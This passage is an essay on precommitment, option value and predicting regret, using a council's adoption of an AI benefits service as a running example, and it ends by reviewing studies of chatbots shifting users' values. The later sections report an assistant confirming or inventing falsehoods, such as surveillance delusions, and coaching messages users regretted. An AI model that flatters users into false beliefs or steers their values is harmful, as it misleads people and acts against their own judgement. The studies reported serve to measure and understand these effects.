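The saver who skips a deposit probably still wants to have money for the school fees, but precommitment is harder to justify when the later self will want something different for its own sake. Pettigrew retells a story by Parfit about a nineteenth-century Russian count, whom he calls Pyotr. As a young socialist who will inherit vast estates, Pyotr signs a document that will give the land to the peasants when his father dies. Only his wife, Anna, can cancel it. Pyotr has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel the document. Years later, he asks her to cancel it.

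Parfit thought Anna should refuse. Normally, the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. But Parfit concluded that the older Pyotr cannot release Anna, because he is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the young man she made the promise to.

Parfit's story may be persuasive partly because the peasants arguably have the better claim to the land. Suppose instead that the young Pyotr cares only for his estates, fears that he will become a socialist, and makes Anna promise never to let him give them away. Few people would think she must keep that promise against the wishes of the older, more generous man. His values have changed just as much as in Parfit's version, so the distance between the two selves can't fully explain our reaction to the original story.

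Pettigrew gives the example of Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires. If he opts in, he can never opt out. He wants to opt in, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks he should opt in, because a self with such different values deserves less weight. Suppose Fernando now rates opting in at 8 and staying out at 6, while his retired self will rate them at 4 and 9. Opting in wins if the retired self gets less than 2/7 of the weight. If the retired self would rate staying out at 16 instead of 9, opting in wins only if that self gets less than 1/7.

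Pettigrew expects later values to get less weight as they become more extreme, so that Fernando still opts in, but this only works if the weight shrinks fast enough. A better defence of Fernando's pledge is that it leaves his later self 90% of the pension, although he is still being generous at that self's expense.

Brevity is one possible mark of a lapse. Pettigrew observes that temptation often lasts only as long as someone is logged on or sitting at the poker table, and that in such cases people readily side with the earlier preference. They are less ready to do so when a change lasts, as it does for many new parents. By this mark, Pyotr and Fernando undergo real changes of values. But duration is only a rough guide to whether a preference deserves respect, since an addiction can last for decades, and a man at a funeral might see how badly he has treated his brother, but only for an afternoon.

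Perhaps it matters more whether the person endorses the new preference on reflection. Someone who lights a cigarette while wishing he didn't want it is plainly lapsing. Many theories of autonomy require such endorsement, but Pettigrew asks when it must happen. An addict may count as autonomous if it is enough to endorse a preference while having it, but many parents will not count as autonomous if they must have endorsed it beforehand. The older Pyotr may have thought as hard about property as the younger one did, so this test gives Anna no reason to ignore him.

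New information can justify a change of course by the earlier self's own standards. Fernando might learn that the charities waste their money, or that one of his children is seriously ill. A sensible binding allows for such cases. John's accounts let savers withdraw without penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a natural disaster, though nobody used this provision during the six months of the study. But we cannot use new information to tell lapses from changes of values, since both can occur without it.

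Anna could also ask whether some later Pyotr would approve of the binding. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options. A nudge passes if the people it influenced are happy with it once they know how it worked. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a reluctant man adopt a child. He comes to love the child and is glad the government used these methods, so they pass the test, although they seem incompatible with his autonomy. The test is convincing only if the influence did not itself produce the approval.

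With that condition, it works well for temptation. The man on social media may resent the app at five past one, but by half past he has his old preference back and is glad of the app, whereas Pyotr's old preference never comes back. Pettigrew points out that binding takes options away from a later self, which reduces that self's autonomy if autonomy belongs to each self separately. If autonomy belongs to the whole person, binding can be a way of directing one's own life. This second description fits the man with the app, who approves of the arrangement before and after, but it fits Pyotr badly because he may spend half his life opposed to being bound.

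### Governments and constitutions

Governments also make plans that they will later want to abandon. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that this can happen even if a government never becomes impatient and its aims stay the same. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, and the government announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, protecting their houses will be worth the cost, so a government that cares about its citizens will do it. People foresee this and build. Patents raise the same problem. The promise of a monopoly encourages inventors, but once they have invented something, the public would gain if anyone could copy it.

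The case for binding is stronger here than in Pyotr's story, because the earlier and later governments want the same things. Both would prefer that people had believed the announcement and built elsewhere. Similarly, an AI developer's promise to pause if its systems become dangerous may be hard to believe, because the developer will have the most to lose from pausing when the promise requires it.

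Kydland and Prescott favoured simple rules that are difficult to change except in an emergency, and suggested that new rules for economic policy could take effect only after two years. Strotz had proposed a similar delay for individuals. He would trust a man in the 1950s to decide how to divide his money between 1960 and 1970, provided the arrangement started a couple of years after the decision, but he distrusted commitments that gave immediate pleasure and left the person worse off later. A delay removes the temptation of immediate pleasure, but it does not help if the man will have different values in 1970. Fernando's pledge easily passes Strotz's test because his retirement is so far away.

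The political theorist Jon Elster compared constitutions to Ulysses' ropes in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). A society might protect free speech while it is calm, in case a frightened majority later wants to silence people. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster came to doubt the comparison. Ulysses bound himself, whereas people who write constitutions often want to bind their opponents and successors. Ulysses also had a crew to keep him tied up, while a society usually has nobody outside it to hold it to its constitution.

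Elster's first doubt would apply if the city council required a two-thirds vote to bring back the benefits caseworkers. The rule would also bind the AI service's opponents and all future residents, though supporters might call it a precaution against panic after a scandal about the service. Requiring two ordinary majorities a year apart would guard against panic too, and it would still let the council bring the caseworkers back if residents' values changed lastingly.

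### Regret on both sides

Strotz remarked that people who precommit should expect to regret it, at least for a moment, because otherwise the precommitment would have been pointless. If the woman with the β of 0.5 has bound herself, on day 10 she will wish she were free to take the 6 units. If she hasn't, she will take them, and on day 11 she will wish she had waited for the 10. So a forecast that she will regret being bound is not, by itself, an objection to binding her.

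The timing of the regret is more useful. Her regret at being bound will be over in a day, whereas her regret at having given in starts only when the temptation has gone. Regret that outlasts the temptation can also count against a binding. When the defaulters in John's study turned down a second account, they no longer had a weekly deposit to make, so their refusal is better evidence that the contract was bad than a complaint in the first week would have been.

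If Anna kept her promise, Pyotr's regret would last. If he had never bound himself, he would have grown old as a contented landowner, and no later self would have wished for the binding. The young Pyotr would have been appalled at that prospect, but a forecast of regret omits his objection because regret concerns only past choices. For the same reason, counting regret alone will tend to favour leaving the later self free whenever values change permanently. If Anna should still refuse to release him, her reason must be what the young Pyotr wanted or what the peasants are owed.

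## What is it worth to keep a choice reversible?

Someone who distrusts her later values may want to bind herself now, but someone who is only unsure what she will know or want later has reason to give something up to keep her choices open. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value a choice has because it leaves later choices open. Shoppers pay for option value when they choose an expensive store that accepts returns over a cheap one that doesn't. The city council would pay for it if it kept a few benefits caseworkers on the payroll in case residents turned against the AI service.

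### Waiting for information

The idea comes from the economics of conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wild area that its owner could develop now or later, when nobody yet knows how much people will value it as wilderness. They showed that comparing the average estimate of that value with the profit from development undervalues preservation if the owner will learn more before deciding again. An owner who preserves the land can use what they learn, developing it if the wilderness turns out to be worth little and keeping it if it turns out to be worth a lot, but once the land is developed, the same information comes too late to use. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, made much the same argument.

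The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a prospect of learning. If the owner will know no more in ten years than she does today, waiting only postpones the same uncertain decision.

This result implies that waiting is worth more than the averages suggest, but acting now may still be worth more than waiting. The result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices, whereas the council could give the AI service a fifth of the claims. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) found that some of the conclusions need to be modified when development can be partial. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the prospect of learning favours flexibility more widely than economists had recognised, but not when people are very reluctant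 to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

### Not knowing what one will want

In Arrow and Fisher's problem, the owner learns about the world. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose a set of options now and pick one later. Kreps's theory can describe someone who is unsure of her own future tastes.

Suppose a woman is booking a restaurant for next week. She thinks she is equally likely to want fish or meat when the day comes. Whichever she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other 4. A restaurant that serves only fish is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and so is one that serves only meat. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, because she will always get what she wants, so she would give up as much as 3 to book it. In symbols, a menu *M* is worth

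V(*M*) = Σₛ P(*s*) × max U(*x*, *s*),

where each *s* is a taste she might have, P(*s*) is its probability, and the maximum is over the dishes *x* on the menu.

Kreps's theory of preference for flexibility assumes that a menu is never worse than a smaller menu contained in it. His theorem also assumes that if some extra dishes don't improve a menu, they don't improve a longer version of it either. People who expect to be tempted violate the first assumption. A dieter may prefer a restaurant with no cake, and the young Pyotr preferred a future in which he could not keep his estates. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends the theory to people who want commitment in some circumstances and flexibility in others.

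The formula also values each dish by the taste the woman will have when she eats it. Nobody objects to this with fish and meat, but the young Pyotr would have objected strongly to valuing his estates by a landowner's tastes. Using the formula therefore means assuming that the later preferences are the ones that count.

Her willingness to pay for the longer menu doesn't reveal how likely she thinks a craving for meat is, or how much it would matter to her. She would pay the same if the craving were half as likely but mattered twice as much. Likewise, if a council pays for the right to cancel a contract, we can't tell whether it thinks regret is likely or thinks regret is unlikely but would be serious. Kreps later reinterpreted his theory as a model of unforeseen contingencies. On that reading, a person can value flexibility without being able to list what might change her mind, which makes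 the theory useful to someone facing a transformative experience.

### The council's calculation

Suppose the council is planning for two five-year periods. The old office is worth 0 in each, and the AI service is worth 10 in the first. In the second, judged by the values residents will hold then, the service is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The council will know which of the two it is before the second period begins.

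Permanent adoption is worth 10 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = 8. If the council waits, it gets nothing from the service in the first period and then adopts it only if residents will approve, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it adopts the service now but can bring the caseworkers back, it gets 10 in the first period and 6 on average in the second, for a total of 16 minus the cost of keeping the choice reversible.

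So a 40% chance of serious regret does not favour delay here. Waiting gives up a certain gain of 10 to avoid a 40% chance of losing 20, an average loss of 8. Delay would be better only if the chance of regret were above 50%. The prospect of learning does help the case for waiting. Without it, adopting in the second period would be worth −2 on average, so the council would keep the old office and waiting would be worth 0 instead of 6. But 6 is still less than the average of 8 from adopting now.

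Reversibility is worth up to 8, the difference between 16 and 8. The council doesn't have to pay for it in advance. If bringing the caseworkers back would cost 5, and the council would do so only if residents disapproved, which has a probability of 0.4, the expected cost is 0.4 × 5 = 2. If bringing them back would cost more than 20, residents would rather put up with the service, and the choice would be irreversible in practice.

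All of this depends on judging the second period by the values residents will hold then. By present values, the service is worth 10 in each period whatever later residents think of it, so permanent adoption is worth 20. Reversibility then lowers the expected value by 4, because there is a 40% chance that later residents will cancel something the present residents value at 10. The present residents should therefore be willing to give up as much as 4 to prevent reversal.

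The result is different if residents will turn against the service only because of what an audit finds. Permanent adoption is then worth 8 by their present values too, and they should pay for an exit. Everyone can therefore accept the option value that comes from learning facts, but a change in preferences creates option value only for someone who gives those later preferences some weight.

With Pettigrew's weights, the value of reversibility depends on how much weight residents' later values get. If residents disapprove and their later values get weight *w*, the service is worth 10 × (1 − *w*) − 20*w* = 10 − 30*w* in the second period. The ability to cancel it is worth 0.4 × (30*w* − 10), or 12*w* − 4. This is 8 if only the later values count, and 0 if they get a third of the weight. If reversibility means giving up 2, it is worthwhile only if the later values get more than half the weight.

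### Minimax regret and the precautionary principle

The council may have no idea how likely residents are to change their minds. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage discussed a rule for such cases, now called minimax regret. "Regret" here is the gap between what an option yields and what the best available option would have yielded in the same circumstances, whether or not anyone feels bad about it. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret theory also uses such gaps but weights them by their probabilities.

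If reversibility costs 2, the council's options look like this, with regrets in brackets:

| | Residents still approve | Residents disapprove | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent adoption | 20 (0) | −10 (18) | 18 |
| Waiting | 10 (10) | 0 (8) | 10 |
| Reversible adoption | 18 (2) | 8 (0) | 2 |

Reversible adoption wins easily. It also has the highest expected value, at 14, so here the council would not need to know the probabilities.

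Now suppose that reversible adoption is impossible. Waiting falls 10 short of permanent adoption if residents still approve, and permanent adoption falls 10 short of waiting if they disapprove, so the two options tie. Because the rule ignores probabilities, they would still tie if the chance of disapproval were 1% or 99%, although permanent adoption is plainly better at 1% and waiting is plainly better at 99%. Ignoring probabilities is sensible only if the council has none to use. It's also odd that the tie depends on which other options exist. Waiting did much better than permanent adoption by this rule when reversible adoption was available, though neither option has changed.

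The precautionary principle is a more familiar guide to irreversible choices. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental harm. Stronger versions of the principle require anyone who proposes a risky activity to show first that it is safe.

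The Rio version fits well with option value. It would let the council spend 2 on an exit without proof that residents will want one, but its reference to cost would rule out spending 50. The stronger version would probably require the council to keep the old office until the supplier could show that residents would not regret the change, which no supplier could show. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that strong versions of the principle forbid every course of action, because doing nothing has risks too. Here, some claimants may lose their homes while the old office is still processing their applications.

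Some theorists interpret precaution as maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. If reversible adoption is ruled out, maximin favours waiting, because its worst outcome is 0 and that of permanent adoption is −10. Minimax regret gives a tie, and expected value favours permanent adoption by 8 to 6. Maximin seems too cautious here, because it gives no weight to the 10 that residents would certainly lose by waiting. It is more attractive when the worst outcome is a catastrophe and nobody knows how likely it is, because the council would then have to make up a probability to calculate expected value.

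### When keeping options open is worth little

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. If a claimant is evicted because her payment came late, a better service five years later won't undo the eviction. The supplier may withdraw its offer, or the experienced caseworkers may retire before they can train the new system. The OECD similarly points out that money spent on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, is hard to recover, so both sides of a decision can involve irreversible losses.

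The council may also learn nothing by waiting. The calculation assumed that the council could find out how residents will feel about the service without adopting it. If residents' values will change only through living with the service, keeping the old office open for another five years could leave everyone as uncertain as before. The council would then learn more by adopting the service reversibly, or in one district, than by delaying.

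An exit is worth having only if somebody will be able to use it. After ten years, a cancellation clause would not bring back the caseworkers or anyone's memory of how to run the old office. If the probability that the council could restore the old office is *q*, the exit is worth 8*q*, so paying 2 for it is a bad purchase when *q* is below a quarter. Spending more to keep some caseworkers in practice might be better value than a cheaper right to cancel that the council couldn't use.

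Somebody must also be willing to use the exit. The residents who suffer most from the service may be few and poor, and many others would have to pay to restore the office. Or residents may adapt to the service until they no longer want the caseworkers back. They will then think that nothing has gone wrong and that the unused exit wasted a little money. But the exit doesn't protect a present resident who fears this adaptation, because nobody will want to use it once the adaptation has happened. A compulsory review after five years wouldn't help him much either, since the reviewers would have adapted too.

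### Are people happier when they can change their minds?

Option value concerns what people can get, but keeping a choice open might also make them feel better or worse. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught 64 Harvard students to develop photographs. Each student made two prints that mattered to them and had to give one away. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, though only one did. For the others, the choice was final. About three days later, those whose choice was final had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the other one, than those who could still swap. Other students, asked to predict their feelings, expected no such difference.

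The students with a final choice may have chosen more carefully, so in a second experiment Gilbert and Ebert let people choose one of two art posters before telling them whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, the 14 people with a final choice ranked their poster higher on average than before, while the 15 who could exchange theirs did not. But when Gilbert and Ebert described the experiment to 89 other students, 66% said they would rather be in the group that could exchange their poster.

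Gilbert and Ebert explain this by proposing that people look for the good in a choice they can't change, but keep looking for faults in one they can. Later experiments offer some support. In *Keeping one's options open* (2011), people who had made a reversible decision felt more regret and had less working memory available, as if the decision were still on their minds.

The evidence that reversibility lowers satisfaction is limited. Gilbert and Ebert's groups were very small, and their main results only just reached statistical significance. No preregistered direct replication appears to have been published. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review, describes earlier research as showing "unequivocally" that reversible decisions bring less satisfaction and more regret, but other results are mixed. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions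 Satisfy, and When They Upset*, the psychologist Rebecca Shiner reused the poster experiment's design and found the effect only in people who usually settle for a good enough option. People who always look for the best option were happier when they could exchange their poster. Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020), in *Reversibility*, found that reversibility lowered satisfaction with choices based on quality but had less effect on choices based on taste.

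D'Angelo (2017), in *Virtual Choice Architecture and Online Dating*, studied a choice with higher stakes. Single students chose a possible date from 6 or 24 profiles, and D'Angelo told some of them that they could change their choice a week later. Among the 99 students in the analysis, by contrast, reversibility made no overall difference to satisfaction after that week. Those who had both 24 profiles and the right to change were the least satisfied, but this difference is significant only on a one-sided test.

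Even if people are less satisfied with choices they can reverse, keeping a choice reversible may still be worthwhile. Gilbert and Ebert note that being able to change is valuable when people know little about their options and could make a dreadful mistake, as with a job or a marriage. A student who keeps the wrong poster, by contrast, loses almost nothing. In the council's example, reversible adoption is worth 14 after subtracting its cost of 2, and permanent adoption is worth 8, so residents' nagging doubts would have to reduce the value of reversible adoption by another 6 to cancel its advantage.

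The effect could matter more if permanence made residents less likely to disapprove. If *p* is the chance of disapproval, permanent adoption is worth 20 − 30*p*. Suppose residents came to accept the service because they knew the caseworkers were never coming back, and *p* fell from 0.4 to 0.2. Permanent adoption would then be worth 14, as much as reversible adoption. No experiment with photographs or posters can show that a city's residents would adapt to this extent. Even if they did, their contentment, like the old clown's gratitude for his broken legs, might not be evidence that the change was good for them.

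## How well can later regret be predicted, and can AI systems alter it?

The council's calculations assumed a 40% chance that residents would come to disapprove of the AI service. A real council would have to estimate that figure. It could ask residents how they expect to feel in ten years, or find out how people feel in cities that already have such a service. Psychologists have tested both kinds of forecast, mostly on smaller matters, and found that people often misjudge how bad they will feel and underestimate how much they will change. A further difficulty is that an AI service may influence what residents later think of it.

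### How strongly people will feel regret

People often expect misfortunes to hurt more than they do. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give examples of people overestimating how unhappy they would be in a dormitory they hadn't wanted, two months after a break-up, or five years after being denied tenure.

Someone can be unhappy about a dormitory without having chosen it, so these examples don't settle how well people predict regret. Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) studied regret directly in *Looking forward to looking backward*. In one experiment, students arranged household products by price in two ways, then picked the arrangement they thought more likely to be right. They expected to feel more regret if the arrangement they had rejected turned out to be correct than if both were wrong, but students in the first situation felt no more regret than those in the second. Subway riders also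 overestimated how much they would regret just missing a train. Gilbert and his colleagues think people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise, so those who pay to avoid regret may be buying "emotional insurance that they do not actually need".

Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, point out that the losing students had been offered a consolation prize, which may have made the loss feel like a small win. They repeated the game without the prize and got the opposite result. The 18 people who had narrowly lost marked their regret at an average of 145.5 on a 225-millimetre line, while the 19 who only imagined narrowly losing marked it at 104.4. The real losers were also more cautious in a later card game, where 78% of them refused to risk their winnings on one more card, compared with 33% of those who had imagined the loss.

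This result is weaker than it looks, because Fernandez-Duque and Landers left out 12 narrow losers who hadn't believed what they were told about the games. Those 12 had an average regret of only 95, and including them would lower the real losers' average to about 125 and halve the gap. Even so, the study gives no sign that people overestimate regret. Sevdalis and Harvey (2007), in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, found errors in both directions. People overestimated how much they would regret failing in a negotiation, but students who got better coursework marks than they expected felt, if anything, slightly more regret than they had predicted.

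Reducing every forecast of regret by a standard amount would therefore be a mistake. These experiments also measured how people felt, usually soon after a minor loss. A resident may overestimate how much losing the caseworkers will upset him but still correctly predict that he will think the decision was wrong. For a council worried about later disapproval, whether people can foresee what they will value matters more than whether they can foresee how upset they will be.

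### How much people will change

*The End of History Illusion* (2013), by the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants described their current personality, values or tastes and those they had ten years earlier. Others described their current ones and those they expected to have in ten years. At every age, people predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older reported over the previous one.

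In another of these studies, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others would pay only $80 to see a concert now by the band that was their favourite ten years ago. The first group seem to have overestimated how long their taste would last, and by this measure were willing to overpay by about 60%.

The main weakness of the research is that it relies on memory. People may exaggerate how much they have changed, perhaps because they like to think they have improved. Quoidbach and his colleagues compared the personality change people remembered with the change measured by a survey that had tested the same American adults about ten years apart, and the two were close. They did not make this comparison for values, which matter more here.

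Another objection is that someone can expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a woman thinks that in ten years she is equally likely to care two points more about tradition, on some scale, or two points less. Her best single guess is that she will care as much as she does now. A researcher who compares her two answers will conclude that she expects no change, although she is sure she will change by two points. This could explain part of the gap between prediction and memory. But if she makes plans that suit only her present values, she still makes the mistake that Quoidbach and his colleagues describe.

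People also make a related error when they do know which way their tastes will move. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin called it projection bias. In their simplest model, the utility someone predicts for an outcome is

(1 − α) × (its utility given her future tastes) + α × (its utility given her present tastes),

where α is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 1 for someone who expects no change at all. In one experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later, at a time of day when they were likely to be hungry. Of those who were hungry when they chose, 78% picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten. Both groups were choosing for the same future hunger, so their present hunger should have made no difference.

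Projection bias also affects which purchases people return. Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang studied catalogue orders for winter clothing and found that if the weather was 30°F colder on the day of the order, the chance that the customer would return the item rose by about 4%. The effect is small, but these customers had a lifetime's experience of changing weather, and people have much less experience of living with AI.

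For the council, projection bias could matter more than the weights it gives to different selves. The resident who rates the AI service at 8 now would rate it at 3 after ten years. He rates the old office at 6, so the service is better for him only if his later self's weight, *w*, is below 0.4. If he forecasts his later rating with an α of 0.5, he predicts 5.5 instead of 3. The service then seems to be worth 8 − 2.5*w*, which makes it seem better than the office whenever *w* is below 0.8. He could sincerely give his later self most of the weight and still choose the service, which that self will object to.

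### Other people's regret as a forecast

Someone who wants to know how a choice will turn out can ask people who have already made it. Gilbert and three other psychologists tested this in 2009 with women who were about to go on a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The second group predicted their own enjoyment with about half as much error. Most of the women still believed the photograph and profile would be the better guide.

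There is good reason to expect other people's reports to help predict regret too, although regretting a decision ten years later is very different from enjoying a short date. A person imagining her future has to rely on her present values, whereas people who made the same choice ten years ago have already been through whatever changes it brings. If 60% of them regret it, that figure includes regret caused by changes in values that she would never have thought of.

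For the same reason, the figure mixes regret from new values with regret from new facts. She also may not resemble the people who chose before her, as in Howard's medical cases. Regret rates for AI services also go out of date. A council that surveyed people who had used such a service since 2024 would learn mostly about systems it could no longer buy.

Other people's reports are probably still the better starting point for a forecast. A resident's imagination is more useful for working out how he might differ from those people, for example because he already finds machines hard to deal with.

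### Changed values or unsteady answers?

Some apparent changes of mind are just inconsistency. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many years of life they would gain, how many children they had and how much they used to drink. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the details rearranged so that people would not recognise them.

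The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they gave an answer different from their usual one between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient, and least consistent when there were more considerations on both sides.

Reversals on this scale can happen without any change of values. Suppose someone has a settled view but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time because she is tired or reads carelessly. If she answers the same question twice, there is a 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, chance that her answers differ. So if a council surveyed the same residents a year apart and 18% had switched sides, it could not conclude that anyone's values had changed. It would learn more by checking whether most of the switches went in the same direction.

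To distinguish changes in values from unsteady answering, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session, estimating how much weight the person gave to each fact about the patients. They then ran pairs of these models on 10,000 new cases and measured how often the predictions matched, correcting for chance. For example, if the predictions of Monday's and Thursday's models match on 85% of cases, and would match on 50% by chance, the score is (0.85 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. If a person often reverses her answers but her models' predictions match well, her values are probably stable and her answers unsteady. If the predictions also differ, her values may have changed.

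Fifty-five people were in the first of these situations, with less steady answers than most but relatively stable models. Another 153 had unsteady answers and unstable models. However, a model fitted to only 60 unsteady answers will vary from session to session, so some of the 153 may just have been answering more carelessly than the 55. They also spent less time on their answers.

Keswani and colleagues also trained a neural network on each person's earlier answers to predict their later ones. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for those who were stable in both. In three of four tests on the unstable group, errors became more frequent over time. This is better evidence of real change, because constant noise would keep the error rate steady, although growing boredom could also raise it.

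Some people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or perhaps because they were getting tired. An AI system serving them should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues admit that choices alone cannot show which it is. They recommend also asking people for their reasons. The same advice applies to measuring later disapproval, because someone may disapprove as a result of a new fact, a new value or a bad day.

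### Can a chatbot change moral judgements?

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight situations were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. In another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After rating each situation, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For half the situations, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to change the participant's rating by arguing for leniency if it was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. For the other half, a second chatbot chatted about harmless subjects, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

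Forty-seven people rated the situations again about two weeks later. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. Over the same period, their ratings of situations they had not discussed fell from 5.58 to 5.38, so the chatbot seems to have lowered ratings by about half a point. It had a larger effect when it argued for strictness, raising ratings from 3.19 to 4.67 over the two weeks, but that result comes from only 26 people.

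The additional movement after the first day was small enough to be due to chance, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over time. A more serious concern is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Someone who gives an unusually high rating will tend to give a lower one next time, whatever happens in between. The situations in the comparison group started near the middle on average, so they would not reveal this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

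The comparison also doesn't establish what caused the shift. One set of conversations was about the moral situation and the other was about pets, so any five-minute argument, even one with a friend, might have changed people's ratings. The chatbot may have given some participants good reasons they hadn't considered, which would be closer to learning than to the kind of preference change that makes later regret hard to interpret. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them.

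*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether chatbots influence people even when instructed to be neutral. The study asked 200 American adults to write advice about three real dilemmas in turn, such as whether a man should take a better job in another city or stay where his partner was happy. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told to help people think and never to recommend a decision. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written list of considerations.

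After each dilemma, participants answered a questionnaire about their values. Those who had talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal goals, especially success and status, and away from social ones such as tradition and caring for others. Compared with people who had read the list, they shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. All three chatbots had similar effects. After the third dilemma, which everyone worked through without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

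The experiments differ in several ways that could explain why one effect lasted two weeks and the other was gone within an hour. Only Teng's chatbot had a target position and argued for it. Teng's participants also rated the same situations each time, so they could remember the arguments or their own last answer. Rahman and colleagues measured general priorities, using a new dilemma and new questions on each occasion. Someone's opinion about one manager and his relative is presumably easier to change than how much they value success. The comparison groups also differed. Reading the list took less time than having a conversation, so part of Rahman's effect may come from spending longer on the problem.

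A shift that fades can still cause regret if someone makes a lasting decision before it does. Suppose the man with the job offer discusses it with a chatbot, comes to care a little more about his career than he normally would, and accepts the job that evening. The next day his usual priorities return. His regret would resemble that of someone who gave in to temptation. Both his earlier and his later self would prefer to have waited, so he has a good reason to wait until the next day to decide. If the shift lasted for years, as it might after thousands of conversations, he might never regret the move. Neither experiment tested repeated use over such a period.

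### Regret in real conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence about AI's influence on users outside the laboratory. It analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. It uses these three conditions because each can lead people to do things they later regret.

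A conversation rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used a version of Claude to rate the potential for each kind of disempowerment in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. They counted a user occasionally asking for Claude's opinion on a moral question as mild potential, and a user saying she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance as severe. Where the potential was at least moderate, they also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or saying she regretted following Claude's advice.

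| | What creates the potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms or invents falsehoods | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user lets Claude judge right and wrong | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves personal decisions to Claude | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

These percentages are low, but 0.076% is about one conversation in 1,300, and people have a great many conversations with AI. The risk was also concentrated in certain subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

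In about 50 of the clearest cases of regret, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached them to write, often during a quarrel. Many said that they regretted it at once, that the message did not sound like them, or that they should have trusted their own instincts. Their values had apparently not changed. They had let Claude act for them and saw immediately that the result did not suit them.

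Another group of about 50 came to believe elaborate falsehoods that Claude had confirmed, for example that the police or the intelligence services were watching them. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of these people expressed no regret and went on believing what Claude had told them. So the more thoroughly a conversation had changed how someone saw things, the less likely they were to complain about it. An outsider can check these beliefs because they concern facts, but it would be much harder to tell if a conversation had distorted someone's values.

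Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for each of the three kinds of disempowerment. The share was well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values, but above average where users had adopted false beliefs.

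Companies have often used ratings like these to train AI systems, which could reward a system for influencing its users. Sharma and colleagues tested one way this could happen. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented messages, then selected the reply rated highest by a preference model, a program trained to predict which replies people will like. The selected replies were neither much more nor much less disempowering than average. This is fairly reassuring about that model, although the model also did little to discourage disempowering replies.

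### What chat logs leave out

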